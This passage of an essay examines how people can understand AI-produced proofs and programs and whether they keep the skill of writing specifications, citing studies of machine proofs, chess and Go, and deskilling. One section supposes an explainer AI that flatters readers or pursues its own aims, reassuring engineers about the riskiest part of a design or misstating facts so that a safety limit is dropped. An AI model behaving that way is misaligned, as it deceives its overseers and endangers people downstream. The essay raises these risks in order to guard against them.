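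Understanding is more valuable when it lets people foresee errors. Suppose a water company uses an AI that has predicted a river's flow accurately for twenty years, and then a fire destroys the forest upstream. A hydrologist knows that rain runs off burnt ground much faster, so she can tell the company that same day that the AI's record no longer applies. Someone who only compares predictions with measurements won't find out until the next big storm. To give this warning, the hydrologist needs to understand rivers and know whether the AI receives any information about the forest, but she doesn't need to understand how the AI works.

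A prediction can also be accurate without being what its users need. Forecasters face a mild form of this problem whenever a model's predicted hurricane track jumps from one run to the next. Lowry explains that the National Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials planning an evacuation can't change their plans every six hours. The model with the smallest average error could still be a poor guide for them.

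In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, made of readable rules, learned from the same data that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained why in 2015. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they survived more often than other patients. Relying on this pattern could have led hospitals to send asthma patients home without the care they needed. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

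The prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk was correct for those who got intensive care, so further tests on hospital records would only have confirmed it. It would have become wrong if a hospital had used it to send those patients home. As with the small networks that were supposed to tell food from poison, the right test would have exposed the flaw. Somebody who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could have added asthma to a patient's record, changed nothing else, and seen the predicted risk fall.

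## Recovering understanding after a result has been checked

People can come to understand a result after it passes its check. The water company could run its dam program while engineers study the code, and put off any irreversible change until they finish. How much this helps depends on how long the study takes. Specialists absorbed some recent mathematical results within weeks. But Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the proof to take years.

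Some mathematicians object to releasing a result first and understanding it later. Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Levent Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He wrote that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but now it can exist without that understanding. He compared the proof to a book that Alpöge had taken off a shelf and that everybody can now try to read.

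In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share and gain insight from, so they would not call the Lean files a proof. The files might become one later under that definition, but that wouldn't change what people can do with the theorem today, such as test whether a number is prime.

### Specialists who rewrote a machine's proof

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better than the grid, so that for some constant *C* the number of pairs is at most

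$$n^{\,1 + C/\log\log n}.$$

In May 2026, an OpenAI model found arrangements with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ. For any constant *C*, *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below δ.

Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a short, "digested" version of the argument on the day OpenAI announced the proof. They presumably saw the proof beforehand, so they probably needed more than a day to understand it. Kallel and El Louadi describe how the five traced its main ideas to earlier mathematicians, which showed other specialists where to start reading. Sawin later supplied an explicit constant, and Gowers said he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

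In June, an OpenAI employee had one of the company's models write a complete Lean proof of the same counterexample. The proof took 1.2 million lines and had to include deep theorems of number theory that the five mathematicians could simply cite. A weaker result has a much shorter proof. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a Lean version of a one-page argument by Alpöge, which shows that no constant *C* works in Erdős's formula. This refutes the conjecture as Erdős stated it, but doesn't by itself give a fixed δ.

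The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was far easier to check, but making sense of it took a separate effort. The conjecture said that a polynomial map from a space to itself has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A computer can confirm a counterexample by calculating the determinant and checking that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify, and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

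Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did more than explain a machine's proof. Their paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026) simplified and strengthened one that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the new one takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this reduces the work by a factor of

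$$(10^9)^{0.0008} \approx 1.017,$$

or less than 2 percent, which overheads in a real program could easily cancel out. The idea behind the method is worth much more than the method itself, because other people may be able to push the exponent down further. Strengthening the result is also good evidence that Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood it, since people can't usually improve an argument they don't follow.

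### Shortening the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof gave readers much less to work with. He released no written version and said one would have taken more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. The true length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and suspected most of the material was unnecessary.

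Volunteers first tried to cut the Lean code by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. This removed only about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including whole theories that Mathlib lacks.

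On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted *grh-lean*, a version they had rewritten with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. An ordinary computer can compile it in an hour or two if Mathlib is already installed, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. A mathematician can now change a definition and find out the same day what breaks.

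Rewriting a proof by hand usually risks introducing mistakes, but here people could run the checkers again. Michael Rubinstein did so the next day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all six kernels accepted the compact edition and that its five theorems were identical to the originals.

A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to understand. Sernau's team also posted a readable edition with documentation and a reader's guide, and its code is about four times as long as the compact edition's. Of the two proofs about sums of two squares, the simpler one was less enlightening. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this relies on Alpöge's joke figure. With 60,000 pages instead, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is very informative, because each line of tightly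 compressed code may need a lot of explaining.

### Who understands the Riemann proof so far

The general plan of the argument is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas on the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's website, divides the argument into 14 components and three main steps.

Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part β greater than ½. Certain running totals over the prime numbers up to *x* would then swing up and down by about *x*^β. The first step of the proof shows that suitable totals of this kind stay below

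$$x^{\frac12 + 9\varepsilon}$$

throughout long stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), with *Y* as large as needed and ε as small as needed. The second step shows that this rules out the zero. If β were 0.6, for example, taking ε = 0.01 would give a limit of *x*^0.59, and the swings would eventually be too big. The third step uses a symmetry that mathematicians have known since Riemann. The zeros in question come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so a zero to the left of ½ would have a partner to the right, and no such partner exists.

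The atlas describes the second and third steps as well understood. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, which relies on advanced tools from several parts of number theory. Lean has separately checked that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the bound in the first step holds. A reader can therefore study the last two steps, take the first on trust, and know that the steps fit together, whereas an ordinary unfinished explanation could contain an unnoticed mistake in how they connect.

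Rubinstein covered the first step in more detail in a guide he wrote with the help of the AI tools Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version appeared the day after Alpöge's release and had 164 pages; the second appeared a day later and had 265. The guide aims to retell the argument in the style of classical number theory, but it reduces the crucial bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Rubinstein took some inputs from the Lean code and lists what he still has to write up.

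Other attempts show that the original files are of little help. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map, uses a program to guess which field of mathematics each file belongs to. Its guesses match a language model's reading of the same file only about half the time.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Specialists are clearly learning something from it. But the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded its million-dollar prize for the problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification isn't enough under the institute's rules, because mathematicians must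 also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance.

### Why some results take longer

Torres says Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them. The first was a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Somebody has to recover the ideas from such a proof before anyone can judge or simplify them. The Riemann proof also seems to draw on so many fields that few people, if any, know all of them well.

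Kallel and El Louadi think the main obstacle is a shortage of qualified readers. They contrast the unit distance result with the dispute over OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture, and argue that the amount of material can't explain the difference, because each of OpenAI's August results gives people less to read than the May argument did. That is true only for somebody who just wants to check that a formal statement is correct. Somebody who wants to know why the theorem holds also has to read the August proofs, which average about two megabytes each, because the statements reveal nothing about the ideas in the proofs.

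Their point about readers is stronger. If a certified result costs *g* to produce and an expert needs *a* hours to audit its statement, then a budget *B* and a supply of *H* expert hours allow

$$\frac{B}{g} \text{ new results and } \frac{H}{a} \text{ audits.}$$

OpenAI reported that its August results cost less than $2,000 per problem. At $2,000 each, a million dollars would pay for 500 results. If the experts in a field could spare 2,000 hours a year and each audit took 40 hours, they could audit 50 of those results in a year. Working out why a theorem is true usually takes much longer than auditing its statement, so the backlog of results that nobody understands would be larger than the backlog of unaudited ones.

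Experts might find more time for this work if universities rewarded it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have traditionally received it for proving open problems. Not every result needs a digest, so people could start with those they rely on for something important, or whose methods seem most likely to be useful elsewhere.

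### Learning from chess and Go programs

People can also learn from a system that doesn't explain its choices. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games.

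The researchers then tested these ideas on four top grandmasters. Each grandmaster first looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the ideas, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better than in the first round. The experiment was small, and some of the gain could have come from practice. Still, it tested whether the players could use an idea in a new position, which is better evidence of understanding than their saying they understood it.

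AlphaZero had no model of the grandmasters, and the researchers didn't have to put its ideas into words. They picked suitable examples, and the grandmasters worked out what the examples had in common. This is encouraging for human-blind systems. However, the grandmasters were already among the best players in the world, and they could take in a chess position at a glance, which nobody can do with a million-line program.

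Professional Go players have learned from machines on a much larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) compares more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have played. The professionals' moves improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

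Some of this improvement may be memorisation. A player who copies the opening a program plays most often will get a high score from a similar program without knowing why the opening works. Go players can find out quickly, because an unexpected reply from an opponent will expose anyone who only memorised the moves. A water company that copied the program from one dam to another might have to wait years for a comparable test.

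### Explanations from a second AI

A human-blind system could have searched for the compact edition of the Riemann proof, because a program can count lines. It would have had difficulty producing the readable edition without information about what number theorists find obvious or where they get stuck. It could still help people understand its results by dividing a proof into parts, listing the assumptions each part uses, or supplying small examples. But people would have to write the explanations themselves, and there may not be enough people to do it.

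The alternative is for a second AI that does know about people to explain the result to them. Rubinstein's guide is already partly an example of this, because Claude, Codex and Gemini all learned from human writing. But using such an AI brings back the risk that human-blindness was supposed to remove. An AI trained to write explanations that readers find satisfying may learn to satisfy them whether or not they understand the result. An AI with its own aims could also reassure engineers about the very part of a design that should worry them.

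People can reduce this risk by checking the explanation against the result. Suppose the second AI tells the water company that its program opens the gates at least halfway within ten minutes whenever the lake rises by more than 20 centimetres in an hour. An engineer can turn that claim into a formal statement about the code and ask for a proof. If the claim is false, no valid proof exists. The human-blind system could write the proof, since the task is purely technical.

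People have to recover understanding claim by claim, because a valid certificate supports only the statement it proves. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the written proof and the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result don't correspond. The theorem can be true even if the written argument fails, and someone who learned from the written version might reuse a step that doesn't work.

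An explanation can also mislead people by leaving something out. The second AI could prove everything it says about the dam's gates and still not mention that they move hundreds of times a day. The company could ask another AI, preferably from a different developer, to look for omissions. Engineers could also test themselves as the grandmasters did, by predicting what the program will do in ten new storms and comparing their answers with a simulation. If they often guess wrong, they haven't understood the program, however clear the explanation seemed. A simulation that leaves out the motors won't reveal the wear on them, but an engineer who watches the gates might notice it.

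It would also be safer to treat an explanation as a possible reason to run more tests or stop using a program, but never as a reason to remove a precaution. If engineers use what they have learned to design a program for another dam, they can specify and check the new program separately, so a mistaken explanation should mostly just waste their time.

This protection is weakest when the explanation affects the specification. Suppose the second AI says, while explaining the program, that nobody fishes below the dam in winter. If the engineers believe this, they may drop the limit on how fast the river can rise between December and March. The checker would then accept a program that sends a dangerous wave downstream in January, and the engineers could not learn from the certificate whether anyone was there.

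## Whether people keep the skill of writing specifications

Even if an AI writes, proves and explains the water company's program, somebody at the company still has to notice that the specification leaves out the people fishing downstream. There is an argument that people will gradually lose this ability. They write good specifications because they know how solutions tend to fail, and they learn that by working through solutions, as Mathy Vanhoef did when he read the Wi-Fi code. If nobody works through the results that AI supplies, people will stop learning how solutions fail. Specifications will then get worse, and the checker will still accept any result that meets them.

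Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. But skills fade without use, so the operator faces the hardest cases with less practice than before. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had often run them by hand, and relied on skills their successors would never acquire.

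The same may be true of specifications today. Most engineers who write them for an AI spent years writing programs themselves, so the quality of their specifications is poor evidence of how well engineers will write them in twenty years.

### Where good specifications come from

People get more reliable code from a language model if they first think about how it could fail. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write Python programs with ChatGPT, such as one that suggests meeting times. A third could start straight away. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest filled in a longer template, which also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, which unusual cases might arise and how to break ties. The short template reduced failures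 on hidden tests by 8.7 percent and the long one by 47.2 percent.

This supports the first step of the argument but weakens the second. Onagh and Nayebi had balanced the groups for experience, so the people with the long template didn't know more about failed programs than the others. A list of headings was enough to make them think of problems they would otherwise have missed. However, the headings closely matched the kinds of failure that the hidden tests covered. Somebody who knew about such failures had to choose the headings, so a checklist can't include a kind of failure that nobody has met yet.

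Specifications also depend on knowing what users need, which people can learn without studying solutions. The designers of the A320's spoiler rule understood the rule well, but that wasn't enough. *Dead Code Doesn't Talk* (2026) describes a course in which 60 students practised finding out what 18 campus researchers, acting as clients, wanted from a piece of software. The students' scores rose on all eight soft skills measured, with the largest rise in empathy with clients. However, the software was a maze game that the students had written themselves, so they did have a solution to hand.

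### What programmers and doctors stand to lose

The best evidence that people learn about failures by working through them comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment in which 52 programmers did two short tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. (The paper reports the gap as 17 percent, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percent.) The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

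How people use the AI also seems to matter. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, so the second group may just have been more eager to learn.

A study in which people spend an hour with a new library can show that they fail to acquire a skill, but not that experts lose one they already have. The most cited evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on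 only on certain days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones.

This 6-point drop has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change over those months could explain it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

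A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The less experienced doctors found more with AI's help, but after they stopped using it their results were not significantly different from before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Norwegian result is therefore less reassuring for engineers whose AI is always available.

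In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

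This evidence applies only loosely to specifications. In Poland, the AI took over the task that the researchers measured. A restricted AI solves the problems while people still write the specifications, so the question is whether people get worse at writing specifications when they stop solving the problems themselves. Doctors also look for something visible, whereas an engineer has to notice that a condition is missing. Shen and Tamkin's study is closer because it measured what people understood after an AI had done some of their work.

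### How well people judge specifications now

Nobody seems to have studied directly whether people get worse at writing or judging specifications as AI takes over producing the solutions. The closest study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), tested people's judgment only once. It showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's output. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were equally confident about both kinds.

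One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion for this function rejected some correct answers when the first list contained repeats. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error.

More experienced programmers did no better. If people learned to judge specifications by working through solutions, those who had worked through more solutions should have had an advantage. This is a problem for the argument, and there may be less skill to lose than it implies.

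But the test did not include the most dangerous kind of error, an assertion that is merely too weak, because every incorrect assertion rejected at least one correct output. Kaufman and Murali also asked how completely each assertion described its function. For the correct assertions, they compared the answers with a measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch, and the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

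### Ten audits a month

Even people who keep the skill may not have time to use it. Kallel and El Louadi limit the number of audits to expert hours divided by hours per audit, and that limit stays the same however fast results arrive. If the experts in a field can spare 400 hours a month and each audit takes 40, they can judge ten results a month, even if 700 arrive.

Any loss of skill would make this worse. If audits took 50 hours and retirements left only 300 hours a month, the experts could judge six results a month. They might also be less willing to do audits. Kallel and El Louadi note that referees used to learn new techniques from the proofs they read, and someone who reads only the statement doesn't get that reward. Auditing is unpaid, and it falls to people who would otherwise be proving theorems. Kallel and El Louadi want journals to make it a named role, with credit and, if possible,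 pay.

They assume that the supply of expert hours is fixed for some years, though they accept that more mathematicians will learn formal languages over the decades. The supply may grow sooner. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that after about ten hours of classes he could confidently check that AI had formalised his own research papers correctly. More than a dozen people in his field have now verified theirs. But these mathematicians already knew what their theorems were supposed to state, and auditing a stranger's theorem takes longer.

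The limit also applies to specifications rather than results. If the water company asks for a better program every month but keeps the same specification, the experts need to audit it only once, as long as the dam and the company's needs don't change. Results that nobody plans to use don't need an audit.

### Reasons the skill may last

If AI does the solving, people may spend more time on specifications and get better at writing them. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that judging whether a specification captures what users intend will become a defining human skill. One person quoted in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) would love to work this way, writing a batch of theorem statements and having an AI fill in the proofs. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), researchers in formal methods and programming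 languages now routinely formalise definitions, which usually only specialist groups attempted a few years ago. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, found that developers were writing down knowledge they had never put into words, as standards for AI to follow.

But practice helps much less without feedback. A programmer whose code crashes finds out at once, while one whose specification is too weak sees only that the check passed. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, people who didn't have to spell out the program's behaviour in detail overestimated their programs' correctness by about 23 percentage points. Other sources of feedback may be shrinking too. Engineers' reports in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggest that reviewing other people's code matters less when they work with AI.

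People may not even get practice writing specifications, because AI may write those too. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), specifications written by language models passed a validation test on 36.0 percent of the problems, compared with 30.5 percent for those written by human experts. If AI does write the specifications, people will only judge them, which Kaufman and Murali's programmers did badly.

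Tools that produce counterexamples are a better answer because they supply the missing feedback. An engineer who sees that her specification accepts an empty lake learns something about how solutions fail without having to understand 50,000 lines of code. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud, most of those who looked for a counterexample did so only after they suspected an error. A tool could look for one every time. Written explanations didn't improve the programmers' judgement, and explanations that left out a condition made them more confident.

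Such tools still miss a lot. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, though the models were older and newer ones would probably do better. The paper also suggests shortening audits by using one well-chosen condition on a whole unit of code, which can replace hundreds of conditions on its individual functions.

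People can also rely on earlier judgements stored in vetted libraries such as Mathlib, and Avigad and colleagues want a library that covers far more of mathematics. But building one takes skill at writing specifications. Avigad and colleagues say that people who formalise mathematics by hand often realise that a concept needs adjusting. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, the mathematicians already working on that project found the code harder to clean up than to replace, so they started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

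Outside mathematics, stored judgements about what counts as correct go out of date. A library's definition of a correct password check, written before anyone worried about timing, would still accept a program that leaks the password through how long it takes to run. A library also won't contain the local facts a specification may need, such as that people fish below a particular dam.

### A study that could settle it

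Records of how people use AI won't show whether people are keeping the skill of writing specifications. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such records mostly show people using skills they already have, and contain little evidence of whether the next generation is acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people now use AI.

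A better study would follow engineers for several years, including newcomers who have never solved such problems without AI. They would all write specifications for an AI to meet. Researchers would randomly assign some to study a few solutions in depth, some to see only counterexamples to their specifications, and some to do neither. Every six months, everyone would write specifications for new problems without help, and researchers would count how many deliberately faulty programs each specification accepted.

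If the engineers who saw neither solutions nor counterexamples did as well as the rest, practice alone would be enough to keep the skill. If they were the only group to fall behind, counterexamples could replace studying solutions. If the group that saw counterexamples fell behind too, the critics would be right that people need to understand solutions to specify them. The tests should include some problems that a vetted library covers and some that need new definitions, to find out how much of the skill a library can replace. The newcomers' results would matter most, because experienced engineers could rely for years on skills they already had, like the operators who had once run their plants by hand.

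The water company has to act before the results are in. Every year, it could have its engineers write a program for a small reservoir themselves and go through the ways the program fails. That would cost little, and some of its staff would still remember what a specification can leave out.
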